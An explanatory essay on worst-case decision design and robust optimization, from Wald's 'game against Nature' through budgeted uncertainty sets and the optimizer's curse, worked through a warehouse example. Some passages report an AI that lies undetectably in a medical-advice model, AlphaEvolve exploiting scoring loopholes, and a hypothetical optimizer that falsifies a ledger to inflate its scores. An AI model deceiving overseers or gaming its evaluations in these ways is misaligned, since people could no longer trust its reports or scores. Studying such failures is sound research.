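# Nature as adversary and the optimizer's own selection pressure in worst-case design

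## What are the two adversaries in worst-case design?

Worst-case design is a way to make a decision when an important fact is unknown and nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on it. The designer lists the values the unknown might take, finds the worst result each available decision could have across those values, and chooses the decision whose worst result is least bad. Statisticians brought the method into decision theory in the 1940s. It is now widely used in engineering, economics and operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems such as factories and supply chains.

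Textbooks usually present worst-case design as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature, who sets the unknown fact to do the most damage. Increasingly, the decision comes from a computer search through a very large number of options. This search is a second, real adversary because it can also do damage.

### Stocking a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse manager must order stock before she knows how much customers will want. Each unit costs $6 and sells for $10, and anything left over is worthless. Call her order x and the demand u. The payoff f(x,u) is her profit, which is $10 times the smaller of x and u, minus $6 times x. She has no forecast she trusts, but she firmly believes demand will fall between 60 and 140 units. That range is her uncertainty set, U, the set of values the unknown parameter u may take.

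| Order | Profit if demand is 60 | Profit if demand is 100 | Profit if demand is 140 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $240 | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| 100 | $0 | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| 140 | −$240 | $160 | $560 | −$240 |

The max-min rule tells her to choose the decision whose worst outcome over the set is best:

max over x of ( min over u in U of f(x,u) )

The inner part fills in the last column of the table. Decision theorists call each figure there the "security level" of its row, as Sniedovich explains in the tutorial *Wald's Mighty Maximin*. The outer part picks the row with the highest security level, which here is the order of 60. Including orders between those in the table wouldn't change the choice, because each unit beyond the sixtieth costs $6 and brings in nothing if demand is 60.

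The $240 is guaranteed if the true demand lies in U, a condition called coverage. The profit cannot be lower because $240 is already the minimum over every demand in U. If demand falls outside U, the manager could make only $40, at a demand of 40, or lose $60, at a demand of 30, and nothing in the calculation would have shown her this risk.

The best order therefore depends heavily on the set. Suppose the manager knew only that demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The unknown is now a probability distribution, and the worst case is the distribution that gives the lowest expected profit. Herbert Scarf found the best order for this problem, a result that *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model* counts among the classics of inventory management. With the prices above, Scarf's formula gives an order of about 96 units instead of 60. Much of robust optimization, the branch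 of operations research that developed around max-min, concerns sets that limit Nature's choices in similar ways.

### A game against Nature

The idea of Nature as a player goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, matched the statistician's problem to a two-person zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The experimenter chooses a rule for acting on data. Nature chooses the true probability distribution behind the data, and the experimenter bears the resulting risk, or expected loss. The match failed in one respect, Wald wrote, because "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" that risk. He still thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for the experimenter to act as if she did, since her choice is unknown. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared different criteria for playing such games.

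The order of play shows that Nature is a fictional player. In the formal game that Wald borrowed, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. In max-min, the decision-maker moves first and Nature replies. Sniedovich gives an example in which one option yields 2 or 3, depending on the state of the world, and another yields 4 or 1 in the same two states. Max-min takes the first option, whose worst payoff is 2. But if Nature were committed to the state that produces that 2, the decision-maker should switch to the second option and get 4, and Nature would then want to switch too. Nature in max-min therefore has no fixed plan and is shorthand for a minimization done separately for each decision considered.

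Nature is also completely predictable. Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, calls Nature a "consistent adversary" because it always chooses the state least favourable to the decision-maker. Real demand doesn't behave this way, but if the manager assumes it does, she has to consider only one demand figure for each order, which removes the uncertainty from the analysis. Sniedovich argues that she then considers only the worst outcome, which can lead to very conservative choices. Our manager orders 60 units, and if demand turns out to be 140, she makes $320 less than she could have.

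The economist Kenneth Arrow objected to this in 1951 with an example that Sniedovich's tutorial reproduces. One action pays 100 or nothing, and the other pays 1 for certain. Max-min chooses the certain 1. That might make sense against an opponent determined to deny us the 100, but, Arrow wrote, "No such motive can be ascribed to Nature." The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent later answered that a malevolent nature is "just a device" for working out a lower bound on how a decision rule will perform. This seems right, since the bound is valid whether or not nature is hostile. But that doesn't mean one should choose by the bound alone. Leonard Savage proposed choosing by regret instead, which is the gap between what a decision earns and what the best decision would have earned in the same circumstances. Our manager would then order 92 units, and her profit would never be more than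 $192 below what she could have earned with perfect foresight.

### Wiener's two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (first published in 1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished a hostile adversary from one that is merely unknown. He wrote that the scientist plays against disorganization and must ask which sort of devil it is. A Manichaean devil is a real opponent that wants to win. It bluffs, keeps its policy secret, and changes that policy when we begin to work it out. An Augustinian devil is only the measure of our own weakness. It may take all our resources to uncover, but it will not change its ways just to confound us. The name comes from St Augustine's notion of evil as incompleteness, which Wiener invokes in a passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine*.

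Wiener thought the two adversaries call for different habits of mind. A physicist has time to blunder and try again, because nature won't adapt to his methods, so his success depends on his best moments. A chess player's success depends on his worst moments, because an alert opponent will exploit any mistake.

Demand for warehouse stock is Augustinian in that it doesn't depend on what the manager ordered. Nature in the max-min formula is a hybrid. It responds to the order as an opponent would, but its policy is known and fixed, and it can only choose demands within U. The formula in effect has the manager prepare for ignorance of demand as if it were an opponent.

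Some recent work considers, alongside nature, an adversary that deliberately deceives. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who asks an AI system for medical advice without knowing whether the system wants to help or to do harm. The payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient alone. The designer knows that 40% of patients need treatment, and gives the AI a new attribute that happens to split the population 40 to 60. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients in need and the AI reports this truthfully, so the average payoff is 0.4. At worst, the attribute is just as informative but the AI lies. It reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with everything the designer can check.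 The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and the average payoff is −0.6. Without the AI, the designer would have treated nobody and received 0.

The two opponents in that model are Nature, which chooses the truth, and the AI, which chooses the report. Both choices must be consistent with what the designer already knows. The model assumes that the AI is malicious. The problem we consider from here on doesn't require malice, and to see where it comes from we have to change what is unknown.

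### When the unknown is what to value

So far the manager has known that she wants profit. People often don't know exactly what they want, or can't write it down. A value function scores options, plans or outcomes by how good they are. In machine learning, the most familiar kind is a reward function, which gives the score that a system learns to increase.

Suppose demand is now certain, and the warehouse has 100 pallet spaces to divide between a profitable snack and a medicine that the town relies on. Let x be the number of spaces for medicine. One value function looks at profit and gives 400 − 3x. Another looks at how well the warehouse supplies the town and gives 5x. The owners accept either as a reasonable statement of what the warehouse is for, and can't agree on which. These two functions make up their admissible set, V: the value functions that the designers accept as possible or reasonable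 statements of what is wanted. Put v in the place of u, let the payoff f(x,v) simply be the score v(x), and the rule is the same as before:

max over x of ( min over v in V of v(x) )

With fewer than 50 spaces for medicine, the imaginary opponent picks the supply function, and with more than 50 she picks profit. Max-min therefore selects 50, where both scores are 250. The algebra is almost the same as in the demand case, but here the owners had to put profit and public service on one scale before they could take a minimum, which the demand case did not require.

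Operations researchers have worked with this version for years. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) separates ambiguity about belief, such as our unknown demand, from ambiguity about taste. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage (2015) considered every utility function that fits what is known of a person's preferences, for instance that she prefers one lottery to another or dislikes risk. The familiar drawback is that a large set can make the decision too conservative. This is the main problem that *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) tries to address.

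Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied systems that act over many steps. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and they describe it by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that combination. The max-min policy has the highest worst-case value over the reward functions in a "feasible reward set". That set might come from an expert's bounds, answers to questions such as whether a given reward is at least b, or observations of how people behave. Regan and Boutilier prefer Savage's regret because they find max-min too cautious, but their regret version also has an imaginary adversary choosing the reward.

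Developers of language models now do something similar. They commonly fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. Any one reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, so one option is to fit several and take the lowest score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists this method as worst-case optimization.

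Coverage carries over as well, and now means that the true value function, v*, belongs to V. Theorists often assume this. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, start from the "realizable case", in which the true reward function belongs to the class that the learner considers. Under this assumption, the one-line proof from the warehouse works again, because v* is in V and so, for every x, the true score v*(x) is at least the minimum of v(x) over all v in V.

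### The player who is real

In all of these formulas, the minimizing player is only a mathematical device. The maximizing player used to be a manager comparing a few orders, but now it may be a program that searches millions of candidates. A search over many options tends to pick those whose scores are too high, even if nobody intends it to. This tendency is called selection pressure.

Hanneke and colleagues describe a common method called best-of-N. A fixed language model, the reference policy, writes N answers to a question, and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. If one answer in a thousand is bad but gets a top score by mistake, the chance of drawing such an answer is 0.1% with one draw, 63% with a thousand, and over 99.99% with ten thousand. Searching is useful for the same reason. If one answer in ten is good, 47 draws are enough to include a good one 99%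 of the time. Searching harder turns up more rare answers, good or bad, and the reward model has to distinguish between them. Statisticians call a mild form of this problem the optimizer's curse, in which the chosen option's true value is expected to be lower than its estimate.

Mathematicians have met a stronger form of this selection pressure in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, fixed code scores them, and the next round builds on the high scorers. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It rediscovered the best known answer to most of them and improved on several, but they also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the scoring. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes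 a similar tendency on other problems when the score is not smooth. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) keeps the scoring code strictly separate from the evolving code, which made it possible to catch apparently perfect scores that were due to a weak test suite or a scoring defect.

AlphaEvolve's search kept programs that scored highly, including some bad ones that the scoring code had overrated. No one designed the search to be malicious, so it is not what Wiener called a Manichaean devil. But whoever writes the scoring code is still in the chess player's position, because a single mistake may be enough to let a bad program through.

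Suppose a planning program chooses the whole way of running the warehouse instead of one number. Both of the owners' value functions take their figures from the stock ledger. The program may eventually try a plan that splits the space 50-50 and enters every pallet in the ledger twice. Profit and supply then both score 500, so the minimum over V is 500, double that of the best honest plan, and max-min selects it. The imaginary adversary correctly picks the lowest score in V, but both scores rely on the false ledger. A function that counted the pallets on the floor would have given the plan a lower score, but the owners didn't include one in V.

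If the true value function is in V, the guarantee holds for every plan, including one found by an enormous search. If it isn't, the formula puts no limit on the harm, and the highest-scoring plans may be those where the omission matters most. Can the search for a high worst-case score itself cause harm that the worst case does not count?

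## How does robust optimization set limits on Nature?

The warehouse manager had one uncertain number, demand, and only had to decide how wide to make its range. Most industrial problems have hundreds or thousands of uncertain numbers. Even with a sensible range for each, the designer must decide how many Nature may set to their worst values at once, and this decision largely determines how cautious the plan is.

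Robust optimization usually works with constraints, which are conditions a plan must meet. Maximizing the worst-case payoff can also be written this way, as finding the plan with the largest number t such that f(x,u) is at least t for every u in U. *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, deals mainly with "hard" constraints, where even a small violation is unacceptable. In one of its examples, a chemical plant breaks raw materials into components and then recombines them. The second stage can't use more of a component than the first stage produced, so if the yield is uncertain, the plan must work for every yield in the set.

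### Every coefficient at its worst

Suppose the warehouse has a goods lift that carries at most 1,000 kg, and the manager wants to send up 50 crates of three kinds. She knows their weights only roughly. All crates of one kind come from the same batch, so if one is 2 kg heavier than she estimated, they all are.

| Contents | Crates | Listed weight per crate | Largest error per crate | Largest excess for the batch |
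|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tins | 30 | 10 kg | 2 kg | 60 kg |
| Bottles | 10 | 20 kg | 4 kg | 40 kg |
| Sacks | 10 | 40 kg | 2 kg | 20 kg |

If x1, x2 and x3 are the numbers of crates and a1, a2 and a3 are the weights per crate, the constraint is

a1x1 + a2x2 + a3x3 ≤ 1,000

The uncertain weights are the coefficients. At the listed weights the load is 900 kg.

The earliest work on such constraints that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski knew of was Soyster's *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (1973). Soyster let the coefficients of each activity vary over a convex set, meaning one without dents or gaps, and accepted only plans that stay within the limits for every possible choice of those coefficients. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski explain that this amounts to setting every coefficient to its largest possible value and solving an ordinary linear program,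 in which the objective and constraints are all weighted sums. For the lift, this means allowing for 1,020 kg, so the manager would have to leave something behind.

Soyster's guarantee requires only that the ranges are right. But Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call the method "extremely conservative", because coefficients don't usually all reach their worst values together. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), reports that operations researchers neglected the idea until the late 1990s.

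### Cutting off the corners

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's alternative was to replace the box formed by the ranges with an ellipsoid. Express each error as a fraction of the largest error in its range, square the fractions, and add them up. Nature may choose any combination of errors whose total is at most r², where the designer picks r. If r is 1, Nature can push one coefficient to the end of its range, or several of them part of the way, but can't push two all the way. The largest excess weight in the lift is then

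r × √(60² + 40² + 20²) ≈ 75r kg

With r = 1 the manager must allow for 975 kg, and her plan passes.

The square root also appears in the formula for the standard deviation of a sum of independent errors, some of which cancel others. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used this to bound the probability that the total error exceeds the allowance. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, that probability is less than exp(−r²/2), which for r = 6 is less than one in ten million.

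They tried the method on an investor choosing among 150 shares. Expected annual returns run from about 15% for the first share to 20% for the last, and risk rises with expected return. An investor who considers only expected returns buys the last share, and in their simulation either gains 49% or loses 9%, with equal probability. An investor who follows Soyster's method buys only the first share, which can't return less than 12.7%. With r = 1.5, the robust choice is to put the same amount in every share. The expected return is then 17.5%, and the simulated return was never below 11% in 3,600 years.

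However, this investor gives up the guarantee that Soyster's method provides. If all 150 shares did as badly as possible, the evenly divided portfolio would lose about 2%, while Soyster's would still make 12.7%. In the simulation, each return was independently set to the top or bottom of its range with equal probability, so the chance of all 150 being at the bottom was 1 in 2 to the power 150.

The ellipsoid in this example contains no combination of returns that can occur. Every simulated return is at one end of its range, so each squared fraction is 1 and they always add up to 150, but the ellipsoid only contains combinations whose squared fractions add up to 2.25 or less. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out the same thing for another choice of r, and stress that the ellipsoid is not an approximation of the possible returns.

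Coverage, which the warehouse guarantee depended on, therefore fails every time here, but the portfolio still does well. The investor relies instead on a weighted sum of many independent errors probably being small. The ellipsoid is a way to calculate a safety margin for that sum, so "uncertainty set" is a slightly misleading name for it.

### A budget for Nature

The squares in an ellipsoid make the robust version of a linear program nonlinear. Computers can still solve it efficiently, but whole-number decisions make it much harder. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim found a set that avoids the squares. They stipulated that "nature will be restricted in its behavior" so that at most Γ (gamma) of the n uncertain coefficients in a constraint may differ from their listed values, each anywhere within its own range. This budgeted set is now among the most popular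 in practice, according to *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026).

If coefficient j has listed value a_j and can be wrong by up to d_j, the most harm it can do is d_j times x_j. (If x_j can be negative, use its size without the sign.) The robust constraint is

sum of a_jx_j + (sum of the Γ largest values of d_jx_j) ≤ b

where b is the limit. The part in brackets is the protection term. In the lift, the three harms are 60, 40 and 20 kg.

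| Budget Γ | Protection term | Load to allow for | Within 1,000 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 kg | 900 kg | Yes |
| 1 | 60 kg | 960 kg | Yes |
| 2 | 60 + 40 = 100 kg | 1,000 kg | Yes, just |
| 3 | 60 + 40 + 20 = 120 kg | 1,020 kg | No |

A budget of 3 gives Soyster's method, and a budget of 0 ignores the uncertainty. The budget can also be a fraction. With a budget of 1.5, Nature uses 1 on the tins and the remaining half on the bottles, and the protection term is 80 kg. Nature's targets depend on the plan. If the manager sent up only 5 crates of tins, the tins could be at most 10 kg too heavy in total, and the bottles would become the first target.

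That dependence looks like a serious problem for a computer. With 200 uncertain coefficients and a budget of 34, Nature has about 10 to the power 38 sets of targets to choose from, and the best choice changes with the plan. Linear programming duality avoids the search. Introduce a price z for each unit of Nature's budget, and a surplus s_j for each coefficient, none of them negative, and require that

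z + s_j ≥ d_jx_j for every j

Then no attack can do more harm than Γz plus the sum of the surpluses s_j. Let u_j, between 0 and 1, be how much of the budget Nature uses on coefficient j. The harm is the sum of d_jx_ju_j, which is at most the sum of (z + s_j)u_j. Since the u_j add up to at most Γ and none is above 1, the harm is at most Γz plus the sum of the s_j.

For the lift with Γ = 2, setting z = 40, with a surplus of 20 for the tins and none for the rest, gives a bound of 2 × 40 + 20 = 100 kg, which equals the protection term. Duality guarantees that some choice of z and the s_j always matches that term exactly, so the computer can choose them at the same time as the plan. The resulting problem is linear, as Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011) show in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, and Nature no longer appears in it.

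The budget also helps when every decision is a yes or no, as in choosing which roads to take. If up to Γ of the n costs can rise, the planner can find the robust route by solving at most n + 1 ordinary route problems. Bertsimas and colleagues note that if the costs instead come from an arbitrary list of scenarios, finding the route with the best worst-case length is already NP-hard with two scenarios, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. The limits on Nature are thus chosen partly for computational convenience.

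### How small can the budget be?

If no more than Γ coefficients differ from their listed values, a plan that meets the robust constraint is certain to work. In practice nearly all of them will differ a little. Bertsimas and Sim therefore worked out how likely the plan is to fail when every coefficient can be wrong, assuming that the errors are independent and symmetric around the listed values. The probability is at most

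exp(−Γ²/(2n))

The proof is short when Γ is a whole number. Let h_j = d_jx_j be the most harm that coefficient j can do, and let e_j be its actual error as a fraction of the maximum, from −1 (as helpful as possible) to 1 (as harmful as possible). The protection term allows for the Γ largest harms in full. Let m be the smallest of those. If one of those Γ errors is below its maximum, it leaves at least m(1 − e_j) of the protection unused, and the plan fails only if the other coefficients use up all that is left. Dividing everything by m, we find that failure requires

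sum of w_je_j > Γ

where w_j is 1 for the Γ most harmful coefficients and h_j/m, which is at most 1, for the others. A standard inequality for sums of independent symmetric errors then gives the bound. The plan x has dropped out, which matters when a search chooses x.

To keep the chance of failure below 1% with 200 uncertain coefficients, a designer using the exponential bound needs a budget of about 43. Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper estimate, which lowers the budget to 33.9, or about 17% of the coefficients. At that budget, the exponential bound guarantees only that the chance of failure is at most 5.7%. The sharper figure matches a direct count. If all 200 coefficients matter equally and each is equally likely to be at either end of its range, the chance that harmful errors outnumber helpful ones by more than 33.9 is slightly less than 1%.

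With only 5 coefficients, full protection is needed, because a budget of 4 would leave a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) that all five equally important coefficients are at their worst. The required budget grows roughly with the square root of n, so it becomes a smaller share of a larger problem. For 2,000 coefficients, the sharper estimate is about 105, or 5%. The lift has only three coefficients, too few for this kind of reasoning to help much. At Γ = 2, the exponential bound on the chance of overloading is 51%, although the true chance is 1 in 8 if each batch is equally likely to be at its heaviest or its lightest.

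These budgets depend heavily on the two assumptions about errors. Suppose the same faulty scale weighed all 200 items, so that the errors are equally likely to be all at their most harmful or all at their most helpful. Each error is still symmetric, but a plan with a budget of 33.9 now fails half the time. If the errors are instead independent but each has a 60% chance of being harmful rather than 50%, the plan fails about 70% of the time. In both cases every coefficient stays within its range, so Soyster's plan would be safe. A designer who sets a small budget has to be confident about how the errors are related, which is often harder to establish than their ranges.

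### What robustness costs

The "price of robustness" is how much worse a plan is expected to do because of the protection. Suppose 200 crates weigh 20 kg each, give or take 2 kg, for a total of 4,000 kg. With full protection, the manager must set aside 400 kg of capacity, or 10%. With a budget of 33.9, she sets aside 68 kg, or 1.7%, if she accepts the assumptions and a 1% failure rate.

Bertsimas and colleagues measured how much performance robust methods sacrifice in portfolios of ten assets, using 300 months of returns. They compared three robust methods, including one with a budgeted set and one with an ellipsoid, with an exact method that minimized the probability of losing money for a given expected return. When the data were exactly right, the exact method did best, but it lowered the probability of loss by at most about 2 to 3 percentage points compared with the better robust methods.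 The budgeted portfolios were generally more cautious than the others.

Bertsimas and colleagues then changed each return at random by up to 1%. The exact method's portfolios became as much as 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to lose money, while the results for the budgeted portfolios hardly changed. With changes of up to 2%, at least one robust method always beat the exact one. This was a single random trial, though the researchers call the results typical. Solving 600 robust problems took less than ten minutes, while solving 8 exact ones took more than five hours. In this experiment, the robust methods did much worse than the exact one only if the investor could trust the data almost completely.

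### Where the limits come from

The calculations above take the ranges and the budget as given, but designers often don't have good grounds for choosing either. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026), in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, write that after well over 20 years of research it is still "largely unknown" how to construct budgeted sets from data in a principled way.

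One method starts from a list of observed costs and looks for a budgeted set that resembles it. In one illustration, multiplying the observed costs by 1.18 is enough to match or exceed everything in the budgeted set, and multiplying the budgeted set by 1.32 is enough to match or exceed every observation. The product of these factors is about 1.56, so a planner who uses the budgeted set gets a plan whose worst cost over the observations is at most 1.56 times the lowest worst cost any plan could achieve over them. This guarantee covers only past data, and future costs may fall outside it.

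Some limits also turn out to have no effect. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example in which the planner divides one unit of effort between x1 and x2, neither of which can be negative, and must satisfy

a1x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 + a2x2 ≥ 1

Each coefficient is between ½ and 1½, and the two always add up to 2. At least one is therefore 1 or more, and putting all the effort there satisfies both constraints. But no single plan works for all values, because the first constraint requires x1 to be 0 if a1 is ½, the second requires x2 to be 0 if a2 is ½, and the planner can't do both.

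Although a1 and a2 can never both be ½, the plan has to work when either one is. The answer would be the same without the requirement that the coefficients add up to 2. A limit that only links different constraints doesn't restrain Nature in this type of problem, because Nature chooses the worst case for each constraint separately.

The uncertainty set that the designer chooses to limit Nature also limits the designer's responsibility. *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2006) lists as an assumption of the basic method that designers answer for the consequences "when, and only when, the actual data is within this set". The paper also describes a variant that limits how fast constraint violations can grow when the data falls outside the set.

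### The economists' malevolent agent

Economists more often put limits on probability distributions. In Scarf's stock problem, an early example, the manager knew only the average and standard deviation of demand. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share an average and a standard deviation, so Nature can choose some implausible ones. A later approach lets Nature choose only distributions close to a single reference distribution.

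In Hansen and Sargent's work, the decision-maker has a model of the economy but suspects that it is slightly wrong. *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”* (Hansen and Sargent, 2004) describes him as behaving as if "a perverse nature" picks the worst model from a set, once it knows his decision rule. Hansen and Sargent use relative entropy to limit how far the worst model can be from his own. Relative entropy is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the worst model to its probability under his own, averaged using the worst model's probabilities. It is zero if the two models are identical, and small if it would take a lot of data to tell them apart.

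Suppose the warehouse manager now has a forecast for demand: a 20% chance of 60 units, 10% of 100 and 70% of 140. If she trusts it, she should order 140 units, with an expected profit of $360. If she doesn't quite trust it, she can imagine an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt her but must pay her θ = $577 for each unit of relative entropy. If she orders 100 units, the opponent's best move is to change the probabilities to about 33%, 8% and 58%. Her expected profit falls from $320 to $267, and she receives $28 from the opponent, for a total of $295.

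| Order | Expected profit if she trusts the forecast | Score against the opponent | Expected profit with probabilities of 33%, 8% and 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $240 | $240 | $240 |
| 100 | $320 | $295 | $267 |
| 140 | $360 | $254 | $260 |

Against the opponent, the best order is 100. But the manager can reach the same decision without imagining anyone. The opponent's best move is always to multiply each outcome's probability by exp(−profit/θ) and then rescale so that they add up to 1. Substituting this into her score gives

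−θ × log( expected value of exp(−profit/θ) )

with the expected value taken under the original forecast. This is the score of someone who trusts the forecast completely but dislikes risk, and dislikes it more if θ is smaller. She would get exactly the figures in the third column and order 100 units. So would a manager with no special dislike of risk who simply believed that the probabilities were 33%, 8% and 58%, as the last column shows. She would be an ordinary maximizer of expected profit with rather gloomy beliefs.

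*Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) proved similar results for decisions made continuously over time. A malevolent second agent, a greater sensitivity to risk, and suitably slanted beliefs can all lead to the same decisions. The slant depends on the particular problem, and finding it generally requires solving the game first. The result also needs a condition under which it doesn't matter whether the decision-maker or the opponent moves first. That condition failed in Sniedovich's two-option example, where Nature had no fixed plan. Where it holds, one fixed set of beliefs is enough to justify the robust decision.

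This seems to strongly support Hansen and Sargent's description of the malevolent agent as a device. One can delete the agent, make the decision-maker more averse to risk, and get the same behaviour. The device is still useful because, as Hansen and colleagues remark, some versions of the problem are easier to solve and others are easier to interpret. Including an opponent also makes it easier to ask whether the limits are reasonable. In the warehouse example, the relative entropy between the forecast and the slanted probabilities is about 0.049. After 20 days of sales generated by the slanted probabilities, the evidence in their favour would typically be less than 3 to 1, so the manager could easily have made an error of that size without noticing.

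The limit also determines which errors the decision-maker ignores. In the continuous-time models of Hansen and colleagues, the opponent can change the economy's drift but not its volatility. A change in volatility would show up immediately in a continuous record, so its relative entropy would be infinite. This restriction makes sense for guarding against errors that are hard to detect, but it doesn't help someone whose main worry is that the economy will suddenly become more volatile.

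Hansen and Sargent also applied the method to a household's saving decisions, using figures based on postwar American data. At first the household trusted its forecast of income and valued consumption one period ahead at 0.9971 times consumption now. When they made it doubt the forecast, it saved more as a precaution. They then restored its trust and made it more patient by raising the 0.9971 to 0.9995, and it followed exactly the same saving rule as the doubting household. An economist who saw only the savings could not tell whether the household feared a malevolent agent or was just patient. But the two households would value risky assets differently.

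## Can the search for a best decision undo a guarantee about parameters?

The limits on Nature protect a plan regardless of how it was chosen. In practice, the plan usually comes from a search, which tends to favour plans whose scores are too high. To see whether this can break a worst-case guarantee, we start with decisions that have no uncertainty set.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Suppose there are three options, all worth 0, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average, so she expects to gain 0.85 on average but gets nothing, even though each estimate is unbiased.

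The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30, it is about two standard deviations, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes, and with a million it would be about 4.9. The growth is slow because very large errors are extremely rare on a bell curve, and it would be faster if they were more common.

The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. The original paper understated how much disappointment remains in that case, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) gives new figures for three options:

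| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If all the estimates are equally reliable and she has no other information, picking the highest is still the best she can do, even if the result disappoints her. She runs into trouble when she relies on the number itself, for instance to decide whether the winning project is worth its cost.

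If some estimates are less reliable than others, the curse can also lead to the wrong choice. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker believed beforehand. Suppose our warehouse manager knows that proposals for improving the warehouse are worth nothing on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000. One proposal has an estimated value of $30,000 with a standard error of $20,000. Another has an estimate of $24,000 with a standard error of $5,000. If everything follows a bell curve, she should multiply each estimate by

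(variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of the error)

This is 0.2 for the first proposal and 0.8 for the second, so the adjusted values are $6,000 and $19,200, and she should choose the second. Each adjusted value is what she should expect the proposal to be worth, given its estimate, so picking the highest causes no disappointment on average, however many proposals she compares. But this depends on her assumptions about proposals in general being right, and in a new field she may have little evidence for them.

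### Portfolios that maximize error

Investors met a more damaging version of the problem. Mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, selects the portfolio with the best trade-off between expected return and risk. Its inputs are estimates, so it puts a lot of money into shares whose returns have been overestimated or whose risks have been underestimated. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, wrote that the method's major problem is its "tendency to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions". He warned that without constraints it can do worse than investing the same amount in every asset. He still preferred it to many ad hoc methods, provided that investors adjusted the inputs and added sensible constraints.

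In 2006, Mark Kritzman dismissed the charge of error maximization as hype, using two examples. One was a portfolio of eight countries' stock markets with nearly identical expected returns. Errors might seem to do little harm here, since it hardly matters which of several similar markets the optimizer prefers. Michaud (2019), in a comment on Kritzman's paper, tested this by treating Kritzman's inputs as the truth. He generated 60 months of returns from them, optimized using only those returns, and scored the resulting portfolio against the true inputs.

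At the middle of three levels of risk aversion, the best possible portfolio scored 3.3 and an equal split scored 3.0. The optimized portfolios averaged 1.3, so optimizing lost 1.7 relative to an equal split, when it could have gained at most 0.3. In Kritzman's other example, with four very different assets, optimizing did about as well as an equal split. Michaud heads a firm that offers a rival method, so he isn't neutral, but the simulation is simple enough for anyone to repeat. The result probably applies most to investors with short return histories, because five years of returns is not much data for estimating an average.

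### Ninety linear programs

Expected returns are hard to estimate. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied the effects of far smaller errors. They found the optimal plan for each of 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a library of test problems. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) explain in *Robust optimization* that they assumed simple coefficients, such as 1 or ¾, and everything in the equality constraints were exact. They treated the remaining coefficients, such as −8.598819, as measurements or forecasts and changed them at random by up to 0.01%.

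In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal plan then violated some constraint by more than 50% of the required amount. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski report in *Robust Optimization* that the violation exceeded 100% in 6 of those problems and reached 210,000% in one of them, PILOT4.

One of PILOT4's 410 constraints shows how this happens. It requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal plan, one term adds about 104,958 to the sum and seven others subtract about 104,935, which leaves exactly 23.4. If the seven coefficients are really 0.1% larger than listed, the sum falls by about 105, or 450% of the requirement. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the plan violates this constraint half the time, and in 18% of cases by more than 150%. (The 2002 paper gives the size of these errors as 0.01%, but the arithmetic works only with the book's 0.1%.)

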